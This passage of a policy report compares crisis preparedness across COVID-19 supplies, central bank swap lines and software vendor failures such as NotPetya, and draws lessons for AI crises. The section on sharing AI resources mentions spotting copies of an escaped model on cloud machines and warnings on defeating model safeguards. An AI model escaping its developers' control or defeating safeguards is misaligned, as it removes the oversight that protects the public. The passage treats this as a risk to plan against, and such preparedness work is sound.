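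## Surge capacity for masks, tests and vaccines in COVID-19

When governments finally acted in March 2020, many lacked the masks, test kits and laboratories their new policies required. Yet by December, Britain and the United States were vaccinating people against a disease unknown a year earlier. Much of the difference came from whether someone had been willing to pay for capacity that might prove useless.

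### Why idle capacity is scarce

A company that can make ten million masks a month but normally sells two million has to pay for the spare machines every year, though they earn money only in a crisis. Very high crisis prices could in principle make up for this, but the company cannot count on charging them because governments may cap prices or forbid exports. Crisis customers also tend to leave afterwards. The Texan company Prestige Ameritech expanded to make more masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and many of its new customers went back to cheaper imports once the pandemic faded.

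A government has better reasons to pay, since it bears the cost of a shortage. Britain spent about £14.9 billion on personal protective equipment such as masks, gowns and gloves during COVID-19, and wasted almost £10 billion of it, according to Hallett's *Module 5 Report* (2026). Suppose better stocks and contracts would cost £100 million a year and prevent all of that waste in a similar pandemic. They would pay for themselves if the chance of such a pandemic were above 1% a year, or 2% if they prevented only half the waste. The real threshold is lower, because this calculation leaves out the illnesses and deaths that the equipment would prevent.

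In an annual budget, the same arrangement appears as £100 million spent preparing for something that almost certainly will not happen this year. A minister who cuts it can spend the money on patients now, and any shortage will probably appear under a successor. Hallett acknowledges that politicians have to weigh competing demands and may be tempted to deal with the immediate problem instead of one that may never arrive.

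Stockpiles cost less than idle factories, but their contents expire. Most protective equipment has a shelf life of 60 months, so a government that wants a constant stock must replace a fifth of it every year. It can avoid throwing that fifth away if hospitals use the oldest items in their ordinary work. Officials designed Britain's stockpile to last 15 weeks of a pandemic. If hospitals use k times as much equipment in a pandemic as in normal times, the stock equals 15k weeks of normal use. Hospitals can use it all within 60 months, or 260 weeks, if k is below about 17. The national supplier provided only about half the protective equipment that English hospital trusts used, which would cut the limit to about nine. The practical limit is lower still, because hospitals do not want masks that are about to expire. Even so, rotation could have saved a good part of the stock that Britain let expire.

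### Stockpiles that were short, old or out of reach

The United States keeps a Strategic National Stockpile of medicines and equipment for emergencies. In 2009 it distributed a large part of the stockpile's N95 masks, and it never replaced them on the same scale. The stockpile's managers had a limited budget and gave priority to drugs and vaccines that hospitals have no reason to buy, such as those against anthrax and smallpox. This choice was defensible in any single year, but in March 2020 officials acknowledged that the stockpile held only a small fraction of the masks they expected a severe pandemic to require. The Crimson Contagion exercise had already shown that American factories could not fill such a gap.

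The bigger problem in Britain was the stockpile's purpose. The government created it after the 2009 pandemic to prepare for influenza, which was also the focus of its 2011 strategy. The department intended the equipment only for hospital staff treating patients with symptoms. Care homes and family doctors were supposed to buy their own. COVID-19 also spread from people without symptoms, so staff needed protection from far more people.

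Much of the stockpile was unusable. Of 3.8 million masks held in England in January 2020, officials expected only 1.3 million to be in date and usable by April. Wales had no in-date masks of the most protective type. In October 2019 England had less than a quarter of its target number of aprons and gloves. By February, purchases and checks on shelf life had raised stocks to 75% of the target for aprons and 69% for gloves, but a month later Cabinet Office analysts calculated that aprons and some kinds of mask would run out in under two weeks.

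A government can be slow to make even a fairly simple purchase, such as gowns. In June 2019 expert advisers recommended buying 20 million gowns. The board that oversaw the stockpile discussed the recommendation in October, and buying began in February 2020. The department's top civil servant told the Inquiry that this speed was not unusual, because officials had to consult widely across the four nations.

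Usable stock was also hard to reach. England kept its share in a single warehouse in Haydock, in the north-west. The NHS official who investigated the delays called it "effectively a deep-freeze". Workers had to retrieve whole pallets and take them to distribution centres, where other staff split them into smaller packages. The national supplier had never delivered to care homes or family doctors, and nobody had asked it to plan to. With the army's help, the government eventually built a system that delivered to about 58,000 places in England.

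### Standby contracts that failed together

Officials knew the stockpile would run down, so they had arranged "just-in-time" contracts for suppliers to deliver more in an emergency. These looked cheaper than a larger warehouse. Officials checked every six months that the suppliers could deliver, and the national supplier activated the contracts on 31 January 2020, earlier than most other parts of the British response.

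The suppliers then failed to deliver. Other countries wanted the same goods, much of the production was in China, transport was breaking down, and some governments restricted exports. Standby contracts are of little use if every customer invokes them at once. The six-monthly checks could show that a supplier was able to fill Britain's order, but probably not that it could fill everyone else's at the same time. Hallett considers such contracts sensible but faults officials for relying on them without a backup.

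Britain then had to buy in a market where prices rose daily. Officials received far more offers than they could assess, and they set up a "High Priority Lane" for offers that ministers and other well-connected people passed on. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found favourable treatment, but no corruption by ministers or officials in the final awards. Its *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) calls the lane a misguided attempt at setting priorities and attributes it to a lack of readiness rather than bad intentions.

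Some of the £10 billion of waste was a reasonable price for safety. If running out of masks is much worse than having too many, a buyer unsure how many it needs should order more than it expects to use. But British buyers could not easily see how much stock hospitals had or how fast they were using it, so they had to guess at numbers they could have known with a better system.

The search for ventilators had the same weakness. Britain had 6,000 to 8,000 ventilators in March 2020, and estimates of the ventilator beds it would need ranged from 59,000 to 138,000. The government had no inventory of them by type, age and location. Procurement of such equipment had been described as "robust" in Exercise Cygnus, which did not test it in any depth.

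### Tests

Governments cannot stockpile a test for a new virus, but they can stockpile swabs and tubes, and prepare laboratories, suppliers and rules so that a new test reaches many places quickly. The United States and England failed at different parts of this in early 2020.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, designed a test in January and sent kits to state and local laboratories in early February. Many of these laboratories found that one component gave unreliable results even on samples without the virus, and the CDC took weeks to fix the problem. Meanwhile, university hospitals and commercial laboratories had the skills to make their own tests. In normal times the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, rarely interfered with tests that a laboratory made for its own patients. But once the government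 declared an emergency, laboratories needed FDA authorisation for a coronavirus test, which made it harder to use this existing capacity. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before it had reviewed their applications.

The FDA was cautious about authorising tests because a bad test can lead to infected people being sent home. But it had authorised only the CDC's kit, so when that kit failed, there was no other authorised test.

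England had a working test in January 2020 but too little capacity to use it. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news summary of the Inquiry's November 2026 findings, reports that widespread community testing had stopped by March for lack of coordinated laboratory capacity. Public Health England was not responsible for maintaining large-scale testing and had no plan to buy that capacity from others. Lord Bethell, a health minister from March 2020, praised the agency's "fabulous scientists" but said it had no reach into the companies that make tests. His own department was supposed to oversee the agency, and Baroness Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, blames both.

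In 2003, after SARS, a former head of virology at Britain's public health laboratories warned that the country needed an integrated laboratory system. An exercise in January 2018 found that England's two planned laboratory hubs would be adequate but that the country as a whole needed more laboratories. In mid-March 2020 the health department took over testing because it found the agency's expansion plans unconvincing. It set up NHS Test and Trace on 28 May, and the programme cost more than £25 billion.

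After its MERS outbreak, South Korea included private companies in its laboratory network and allowed regulators to quickly approve unlicensed tests for emergency use. Officials met test makers in late January 2020 and approved the first commercial test in early February, while American laboratories were still waiting. The regulator still checked the tests, using a faster process agreed on before the emergency.

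### Buying vaccines before they worked

A new vaccine normally takes 10 to 20 years to reach patients, partly because its developer waits for each trial's results before paying for the next, and usually avoids building large production lines until it knows the vaccine works. Developers work this way because they bear most of the loss if a vaccine fails, while most of the benefit of having one earlier goes to the public.

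A government that buys vaccines at risk takes on the loss if they fail. Suppose a first batch of doses costs £200 million to make and the vaccine has a 50% chance of passing its trials. Making the batch before the results come in has an expected cost of £100 million, because the government would have wanted the doses anyway if the vaccine worked. In return, vaccination can start as soon as regulators approve the vaccine. The Treasury estimates that the British government's COVID-19 spending will total £385 billion, or more than £500 million a day over two years. Ending that spending even a few days sooner would justify the risk.

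Backing several vaccine candidates makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. If each has a 30% chance and their failures are unrelated, the chance that five candidates all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, compared with 70% for a single candidate. Vaccines that use the same technology might fail for the same reason, so it helps to back candidates that use different technologies.

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, a joint programme of its health and defence departments that committed more than $10 billion. It backed vaccine candidates using several technologies and paid companies to manufacture doses while large trials were still under way. Moderna received money for both development and doses, whereas Pfizer paid for its own development and had a government order that depended on approval. Both vaccines received emergency authorisation in December.

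Britain created its Vaccine Taskforce that spring. The venture capitalist Kate Bingham became its chair in May and reported directly to the prime minister. According to the UK Vaccine Taskforce's own account of 2020, it had to secure promising vaccines for Britain quickly, help to distribute vaccines abroad, and set up a long-term strategy for future pandemics. Like the American programme, it bought a range of candidates knowing that some would probably fail. The medicines regulator changed its procedures to assess the evidence faster.

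Britain began vaccinating in December 2020 and gave about 132 million doses in 2021. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* cites a study estimating that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England among people aged 25 or older by March 2023, and more than 25,000 in Scotland. These estimates depend on a model of what would have happened without vaccines, but the benefit was clearly very large.

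Money alone would not have done this. Hallett also credits decades of research on mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus, and earlier work on vaccine technologies that researchers can adapt to new diseases. Oxford's researchers had already used their technology in a vaccine against MERS. The coronavirus was also a fairly easy target. Decades of well-funded work have not produced a vaccine against HIV, and a government could buy a dozen vaccine candidates against a similarly difficult virus and find that none of them works.

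### A factory on standby

In the American vaccine effort, surge capacity that the government had arranged in advance clearly failed. In 2012 the government contracted with Emergent BioSolutions to keep a Baltimore plant ready to make vaccines in a pandemic. In 2020 it paid the company to reserve space there, and the plant took on production for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca.

In early 2021 Emergent found that material from AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's. FDA inspectors reported poor cleaning and badly trained staff, and production stopped for months. The manufacturers had to throw away many millions of doses. No doses from the contaminated batch reached patients, and the American rollout continued because Pfizer and Moderna made their vaccines elsewhere.

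The plant had space and equipment, but too few staff with experience of making vaccines at that scale. Such readiness is hard to buy with a retainer, because skilled workers need production work between emergencies. The same would apply if a government paid a security firm or a cloud computing company to stand ready for an AI shock. The government would have to call on the company regularly, for exercises or smaller incidents, to find out what capacity it had bought.

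### The RECOVERY trial

Early in the pandemic, doctors were giving patients many existing drugs without knowing which worked. The RECOVERY trial, led by Oxford researchers, began enrolling patients in British hospitals in March 2020. It randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs, then compared how many in each group died within four weeks. Staff had few extra forms to fill in, and researchers could add or drop drugs without restarting the trial.

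By June the trial had shown that hydroxychloroquine, which some politicians had promoted, did not help hospital patients. It had also shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among those who needed oxygen or a ventilator. Hallett cites an estimate that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide by March 2021.

RECOVERY could start within weeks because the NHS already had research staff in its hospitals, a national network for recruiting patients, and records that let researchers follow them up. *Chapter 9* of the technical report by the four nations' chief medical officers and scientific advisers adds that a joint approach across the UK made recruitment to trials faster and more diverse. The organisers had to speed up approvals, but they could do that by changing priorities. The hospitals in the network also ran trials in ordinary years, so the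 capacity was already in use.

The success with dexamethasone did not extend to every treatment. In a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), a lawyer for one of the participating groups argued that the treatment programme was slower and more bureaucratic than the vaccine programme, and that this left behind people with weakened immune systems, whom vaccines protected poorly. The submission is not a finding, and Hallett's statement is more favourable, though she notes confusion over who could get antiviral drugs.

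### What remained by 2026

The research network and South Korea's testing arrangements worked because people had set them up and used them before the pandemic. Britain's stockpile and standby contracts, and Emergent's plant, also existed beforehand, but nobody had tested them under demand close to that of 2020. The vaccine programmes were the main success that officials organised under pressure. They relied on existing science and factories, and on leaders with the money and authority to make large, risky investments quickly.

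Britain has kept the research network. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, reports spending of more than £606 million a year on research infrastructure. Most of that pays for ordinary medical research, so the network has supporters even in years without a pandemic.

The Vaccine Taskforce and NHS Test and Trace no longer exist as separate bodies. According to DHSC's *Written evidence submitted by Department of Health and Social Care (EMD0052)*, the new UK Health Security Agency took over Test and Trace's staff and capabilities and the taskforce's functions. A permanent agency may preserve knowledge better than a temporary one, but it is less clear that it can preserve the taskforce's direct access to the prime minister or freedom to lose money on failures. Hallett warned Britain against letting its capability wither and recommended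 a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparedness. The government published its response, DHSC's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026), in October.

The 2026 strategy sets a goal of expanding testing to the whole population if necessary, as part of a programme that runs to 2030. The Inquiry's November report calls for a UK-wide test, trace and isolate system, with reliable financial support for people who have to stay at home.

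England has improved its stockpiles in some ways. It now spreads equipment over several warehouses that staff can reach quickly, and plans for five routes of infection instead of one. The department is starting to rotate stock through ordinary hospital use, which it calls "dynamic" stockpiling, and is exploring contracts that would oblige suppliers to hold raw materials and serve Britain first. These contracts could still fail if a supplier's own government blocked exports.

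Hallett found stocks in England, Wales and Northern Ireland below target in December 2024 and again in June and September 2025. In April 2025 gloves still took a year to arrive after an order, and the department had not committed to replacing items within three months of expiry. She wants at least three months' supply for the whole health and care system, almost no expired stock, and annual inspection reports to ministers. The government's strategy has about £1 billion for health protection in the current spending period, a tenth of what Britain wasted on protective equipment. The Faculty of Public Health, a professional body, says in its response to the strategy that British preparedness "repeatedly erodes between crises" and that the capacity to expand the workforce is inadequate (FPH, 2026).

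The United States has dismantled more of its surge capacity. Operation Warp Speed, a temporary programme, ended in 2021, and the government ended its standby contract with Emergent the same year. In August 2025 the health department began winding down a group of projects to develop mRNA vaccines, arguing that other technologies were safer and more reliable. Many vaccine scientists rejected that reasoning. The decision left fewer candidates for another programme like Warp Speed to choose from, and the first two COVID-19 vaccines that Americans received were mRNA vaccines.

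## Cross-border cooperation, from dollar swap lines to export bans

In March 2020 dozens of governments restricted exports of masks and other medical goods. That month the Federal Reserve also lent more than $200 billion to foreign central banks, through dollar swap lines like those it had used in the financial crisis. Both were responses to the same pandemic, so the difference between them probably lay in what countries were sharing and who had to agree to it.

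### How a swap line works

A swap line is an agreement under which one central bank lends its currency to another in exchange for the other's currency. Central banks needed such lines in 2007 because European banks had bought dollar assets but had few customers who deposited dollars. Goldberg, Kennedy and Miu (2011), in *Central Bank Dollar Swap Lines and Overseas Dollar Funding Costs*, put the dollar exposures of banks in the euro area, Britain and Switzerland at more than $8 trillion in 2008. The banks had funded $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion of this with short-term loans, which lenders could refuse to renew. The European Central Bank could lend euro-area banks as many euros as they wanted, but it could not create dollars.

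Suppose that a euro is worth $1.25 and the ECB draws $1 billion for 90 days at 2% a year. Following the procedure in the Federal Reserve's *Central bank liquidity swaps*, the transaction would run like this:

1. The ECB sells the Fed €800 million for $1 billion. The Fed puts the dollars in the ECB's account in New York, and the ECB holds the euros in an account for the Fed.
2. The ECB lends the dollars to banks in the euro area. It chooses the borrowers and decides what collateral to accept.
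3. After 90 days the banks repay the ECB.
4. The ECB returns the $1 billion, takes back its €800 million and pays the Fed about $5 million in interest.

If one of the banks fails before repaying, the ECB sells the collateral, absorbs any loss and still owes the Fed $1 billion. If the euro falls to $1.10 before the swap ends, the €800 million is worth only $880 million on the market, but the ECB must still buy it back for $1 billion because the two sides fixed the rate at the start.

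The Fed would therefore lose money only if the ECB itself did not pay. Sheets, Truman and Lowery (2018) call this "essentially zero risk" in *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines*. They are defending their own work, since they held senior posts at the Fed and the Treasury during the crisis and Sheets presented some of the lines for approval. But the foreign central banks did complete every transaction from 2007 to 2010 in full, according to the Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines*.

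### From $24 billion to no limit

The Fed's first swap lines, in December 2007, allowed the ECB to draw $20 billion and the Swiss National Bank $4 billion. After Lehman's bankruptcy the Fed added more central banks and raised the limits to a total of $620 billion by 29 September 2008. Two weeks later it removed the limits for the ECB, the Swiss National Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan. Lending peaked at $586 billion that winter, about half of it to the ECB. As markets recovered, banks found cheaper dollars elsewhere, and less than $1 billion was outstanding when the lines expired in February 2010.

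Three months later, the European debt crisis led the Fed to reopen lines with five central banks. In October 2013, the six central banks made the arrangement permanent. It is formally reciprocal, but the New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines*, a history of the programme, notes that nobody used the network after 2010 to borrow any currency other than dollars.

The Fed did not have to design a new network of dollar swap lines in 2020 because one already existed. On 19 March it added nine central banks that had had lines in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020). Six of them, including those of Brazil and South Korea, could draw up to $60 billion each, and the other three up to $30 billion. On 24 March Japanese banks borrowed $89 billion, compared with a daily peak of $50 billion during the financial crisis.

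### Did the lines work?

A European bank that cannot borrow dollars directly can borrow euros, exchange them for dollars and agree in advance on the rate for changing them back. In normal times this costs about the same as borrowing dollars. In October 2008 it cost over four percentage points more per year.

A swap line limits this premium by giving banks an alternative. If the ECB lends dollars at one point above the ordinary market rate while the premium is three points, a bank can borrow from the ECB, supply the dollars to the market and keep the difference at almost no risk. Banks would go on doing this until the premium fell to about one point. Bahaj and Reis (2021), in *Central Bank Swap Lines*, express the limit as

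premium ≤ (swap line rate − market dollar rate) + (foreign policy rate − foreign deposit rate),

where the second bracket compares two rates that the foreign central bank sets, and is often close to zero.

Bahaj and Reis tested this using the Fed's surprise announcement on 30 November 2011 that it would cut the charge on its swap lines from one percentage point above the market rate to half a point. They compared five currencies whose central banks had a line, including the euro and the yen, with five whose lines had lapsed in 2010, including the Australian dollar and the Danish krone. They collected more than 288,000 price quotes from the week before the announcement and the days after the first cheaper loans. The average premium fell by 0.28 percentage points relative to the currencies without a line. It fell by 0.59 points among the most expensive tenth of quotes, as expected from a ceiling,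 which affects only prices near it.

That estimate partly depends on assuming that premiums for currencies with a swap line would otherwise have risen, as premiums for currencies without one did during the same fortnight. When Bahaj and Reis compared only European currencies, the average effect shrank to 0.12 points and was not statistically significant, although the effect at the expensive end remained.

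Their other main test is more convincing. From 2016, premiums jumped at the end of most quarters, when some regulators measure banks' positions. The swap lines then operated once a week. Premiums broke through the ceiling between operations and fell back below it when the next loans arrived. For the euro, the estimated probability that a breach would outlast an operation was zero. The operation dates had been set long in advance, not in response to the market, so it is hard to explain the pattern except as an effect of the swap lines.

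Neither test covers 2008, a period Bahaj and Reis avoid because too many things changed at once to isolate the effect of the swap lines. The evidence that the lines capped borrowing costs is strong, but the claim that they shortened the panic relies on how they work and on the timing. For 2020, a Liberty Street Economics post cites research finding that the arrival of the dollars calmed markets even more than the announcement did.

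### Countries without a line

According to the same post, access to the Fed's dollars at first lowered borrowing costs only for countries with swap lines. Denmark's currency is tied to the euro, but its swap line lapsed in 2010. By the end of 2015, there had been 23 trading days on which its premium exceeded the ceiling that a line would have set.

In October 2008 the Fed gave swap lines of $30 billion each to Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore. Sheets and colleagues say officials hesitated, partly because lending to emerging economies was the job of the International Monetary Fund, but saw these four as well-managed countries caught in a crisis that began elsewhere. *Drawing the line* (Sahasrabuddhe 2019) lists seven countries whose requests the Fed is known to have refused: Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey.

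The Fed's criteria included an economy's size, its record of management and the exposure of American banks to it. Sahasrabuddhe notes that American banks had more at stake in India than in Brazil, and that three of the four chosen countries had higher inflation than some of those refused. She argues that the Fed favoured countries that were open to foreign capital and supported the American-led financial order. With so few cases, it is hard to distinguish this from other explanations, such as doubts about a particular central bank. But the Fed had wide discretion, and countries it refused had no right of appeal. Even under the permanent lines, it could turn down any request, according to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently asked questions*.

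### Masks and vaccines

Governments cooperated less on trade in protective equipment. By late April 2020 the World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees the rules of international trade, had counted 80 countries and customs territories that were banning or restricting exports because of the pandemic, mostly of medical goods. WTO rules permit temporary restrictions to relieve critical shortages at home but require governments to report them, which many had not done.

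Despite Europe's single market, in early March France requisitioned masks and Germany banned exports of protective equipment, even to other members of the European Union (EU). The French order covered masks that Mölnlycke, a Swedish company, was storing in Lyon for customers in countries including Italy and Spain. Italy, then the worst-hit country in Europe, had asked its partners for masks and at first received none. In mid-March the European Commission began requiring permits for exports to countries outside the EU, and member states relaxed the barriers between them. This helped Italy but moved the restriction to the EU's outer border.

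Whether sharing can work depends on when each country needs the goods. Imagine two countries that each make 60 masks a month and need 100 at the peak of an epidemic but only 20 at other times. If their peaks come in different months, together they make 120 and need 120. If the peaks coincide, they need 200, and sharing cannot make up the missing 80. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that harm falling on all countries alike favours cooperation, but such harm also leaves every country short at once.

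Even when outbreaks peak at different times, the country that gives first has to trust the other to help in return. That trust was especially scarce for vaccines. The WHO ran a scheme called COVAX with two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, to buy doses jointly and share them between rich and poor countries. But rich countries had already signed their own contracts, and COVAX depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. India exported more than 60 million doses in early 2021, then halted exports in March as its second wave grew.

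COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until January 2022. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021, when many people in rich countries were getting their third dose.

India was soon reporting more than 400,000 new cases a day, and it is hard to blame it for vaccinating its own people. The planners had relied on a supplier whose government would need the same goods in the same emergency, a mistake similar to that of the British officials who counted on standby contracts for masks.

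### Why dollars crossed borders more easily

The Fed could create dollars at almost no cost and got them back with interest, whereas a hospital that gave away masks in March 2020 had fewer left. The Fed's lending also protected American markets. In 2007 European banks were rushing to borrow dollars early in the New York day, which pushed up the overnight interest rate that the Fed was trying to hold steady. They were also selling mortgages and other assets that American investors held too. Sending masks abroad would have brought some benefit home by slowing the epidemic elsewhere, but a minister would have found that hard to explain to nurses without masks.

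The swap lines were also easier to agree because few people had to approve them. The Fed's policy committee approved them under a power it already had, the foreign central banks' boards did the same, and no legislature voted. *Bankers' Trust*, a study of relationships among central bankers, finds that they arranged the first lines quickly and quietly through personal contacts. The Fed later faced accusations of bailing out European banks, and Congress might have refused if its approval had been needed in autumn 2008, when the House had just rejected the first rescue bill. By contrast, elected ministers decided on mask and vaccine exports under close public scrutiny.

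Later vaccine donations suggest that scarcity was the most important of these causes. The United States kept nearly all of its early doses, then donated hundreds of millions from the summer of 2021, when supply at home exceeded demand. By 2022 COVAX had more doses than many countries could use, though for many recipients they came after the worst waves. The governments and the product were largely the same, but sharing no longer meant giving up many doses needed at home.

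Governments do not always share what is easy to share, though. Information is even easier to share than dollars, yet Wuhan's officials were slow to report that the virus was spreading between people. A country that reports quickly can also suffer for it. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa.

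### Repairs since the pandemic

The WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. They add a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert than the one most governments ignored in January 2020. They also commit countries to helping poorer ones get medical products and money for preparedness. But they contain no penalty for governments that report late, and their protections against travel bans are too weak to have helped South Africa. The United States rejected the amendments.

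The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025, deals more directly with sharing. The WHO describes it as legally binding. Under the agreement, governments may still impose emergency trade restrictions but should keep them targeted and temporary. Its most ambitious part would require participating manufacturers to give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. In return, manufacturers would get quick access to samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens.

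That exchange is not yet in force because countries have not agreed on the annex that would govern it. In September 2026, the main dispute was over contracts, according to Cullinan (2026), *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Blocs representing most developing countries want manufacturers to sign binding terms before they receive a pathogen or its sequence. The EU opposes this, and its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach".

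The African countries have proposed what they call a federated model, in which countries or regions keep their pathogen data and a manufacturer must sign a contract with the WHO to see them. But such a requirement could have slowed the laboratories that began designing tests once Chinese scientists had published the coronavirus genome. A manufacturer may also avoid the contract by finding the sequence in a public database.

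*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean region in November, said that availability somewhere is not the same as timely and traceable access. Algeria warned of a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". After COVAX, these countries' distrust of voluntary promises is understandable. The latest round of talks ended with a commitment to have the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

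### Which AI resources are like dollars

Among the things governments could share in an AI crisis, warnings come closest to dollar swap lines. A government that learns how criminals are misusing a model can tell ten others with little more effort than telling one, and it is safer itself if they stop the attack. The results of tests for dangerous abilities are similar, as are technical signs that would help a cloud company recognise a copy of an escaped model on its machines.

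The Fed owned the dollars it lent, but Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. A government cannot pass on a warning it has not received, and a company may fear that a report will bring lawsuits or help competitors. Some warnings would also help attackers, such as a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards, so governments would probably share those details first with a few trusted partners. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend building diplomatic back-channels and links between experts before a crisis. The history of swap lines supports this recommendation and suggests that countries without such contacts would wait longer for help.

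Computing power is more like vaccines. A chip running one hospital's software cannot run another's at the same moment, and a government could order the data centres on its territory to serve domestic users first. Unlike a vaccine, though, computing power can be lent and returned, over a network and within minutes. Capacity elsewhere could therefore cover part of the gap if a failure hit one region, but if a model used worldwide failed, demand would peak in every country at once, as in the second case of the mask example.

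Restricted models fall between the two. Copying them costs almost nothing, but developers or governments limit access because the models could help attackers or rivals. In 2026, the United States applied export controls to some models. A developer cannot take back a model's parameters once it has shared them, but if it gives access through its own servers, it can monitor use and end it.

Something like a swap line is therefore conceivable for AI. A government could let another country's cyber agency use a restricted model for 90 days to find and fix flaws in that country's hospital software. The agency would choose the users and take responsibility for them, as the ECB does for the banks to which it lends swap-line dollars. The lending government would benefit too, because a worm that spreads through one country's hospitals can reach another's. Such a deal would lack good collateral, though.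 If a bank defaults, the ECB can still repay the Fed in dollars, but no payment would undo an attack planned with a borrowed model. Lenders would probably choose close allies, roughly as Sahasrabuddhe thinks the Fed did.

Countries left out might then have reason to withhold what they can easily share. Wilkinson and colleagues write that many poorer countries care more about access to AI infrastructure and computing power than about writing their own rules. If a treaty asked these countries for prompt incident reports and offered nothing scarce in return, they could bargain over the reports as they now do over pathogens. Reserved computing time or access to defensive models might be a fair exchange, but pandemic negotiators have been working on a similar trade since July 2025 without agreeing on terms.

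## Failures that spread from one software vendor, from NotPetya to CrowdStrike

A vendor cascade is a failure at one supplier that disables many customers at once. The NotPetya attack of 2017 began when intruders took over a supplier's updates, and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 began with the supplier's own mistake. Customers who rely on the same software can lose it within minutes. The governments that competed for masks in 2020 also relied on the same few suppliers, but that shortage took weeks to build up.

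### Automatic updates with full access

Many programs install their own updates. This removes the delay between a patch's release and its installation, which had let WannaCry into so many hospitals, but it also means that customers no longer check updates first. Some programs also run with high privileges, so they can read or change almost anything on a computer. Security products often run in the kernel, the core of the operating system. If an ordinary program fails, Windows closes it and keeps running, but a fault in the kernel stops the whole machine.

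A supplier whose software updates automatically and runs with high privileges is in effect an administrator of all its customers' computers. Firewalls offer little protection because customers have set them to let the updates in. *Cyberattacks in supply chains* (Zhang, Ba and Li, 2026) examines seven major attacks that got past such outer defences by exploiting trust in a third party.

### NotPetya, 27 June 2017

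Companies doing business in Ukraine, including the American drug company Merck, used an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax data to the government. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court decision, quotes Merck's internal investigation. By April 2017 intruders had access to M.E.Doc's source code and update system, and they added backdoors to its updates. Merck's server in Ukraine received the backdoors because it checked for new versions automatically. The intruders could then explore customers' networks while disguising their traffic as routine update checks.

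On 27 June the attackers released NotPetya. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, but they had not designed it to keep track of the decryption codes, so paying was useless. They aimed to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices.

NotPetya could spread through the Windows flaw that WannaCry had used, but it also stole administrators' passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, which a patch did not stop. Adam Banks, technology chief of the Danish shipping company Maersk, said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that the company had installed Microsoft's patch. But the day before the attack, an administrator with access to the whole network had logged in to the server that ran M.E.Doc. With that administrator's credentials, NotPetya infected 55,000 of Maersk's user devices and 7,000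 servers in seven minutes. At Merck it infected about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000.

NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft. In February 2018 Britain and the United States attributed the attack to the Russian government, and the White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history", as Fortune (2018) reported.

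### How Maersk rebuilt its network

NotPetya left only eight of the 3,492 computers in Maersk's Copenhagen office working. The worst loss was Active Directory, the Microsoft service that stores a company's users, machines and permissions, because Maersk could not restart its network without it. The only surviving copy was in Lagos, where a power cut had taken the server offline. Banks recounts in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* that the local administrator removed the hard drive and the company's jet collected him and the drive. He estimates this saved up to four weeks.

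Maersk's chairman said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Banks says it took three months to be fully back online. Both accounts could be true if Maersk had working machines after ten days and spent the remaining time restoring everything that ran on them. Maersk's security chief told Dark Reading that taking nine days to recover Active Directory "isn't good enough".

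Maersk also needed 10,000 extra people from the consultancies Deloitte and IBM. When Banks phoned Microsoft's chief executive, he learned that other companies had already called that day. In a wider attack, many more victims would have needed the same engineers, much as countries all turned to their mask suppliers at once during the pandemic.

Meanwhile staff kept the ships moving with manual procedures, and Maersk's volume fell by only about 20%. Banks says 95% of containers arrived on time, largely because port authorities let goods through for four weeks and accepted the paperwork afterwards. He thinks they agreed because Maersk had been open about the attack. Maersk put its losses at about $300 million, including lost revenue, but Banks said in 2025 that the attack and recovery had cost $700 million, not counting lost revenue.

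### Losses passed on to customers

Companies that NotPetya did not infect also lost money. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight listed companies that the attack hit directly, including Maersk, Merck and a FedEx subsidiary, and used a commercial database to find 233 of their customers. It compared each customer with companies of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from the eight. The estimated effect is the change in the customers' profits after the attack minus the change in the other companies' profits over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

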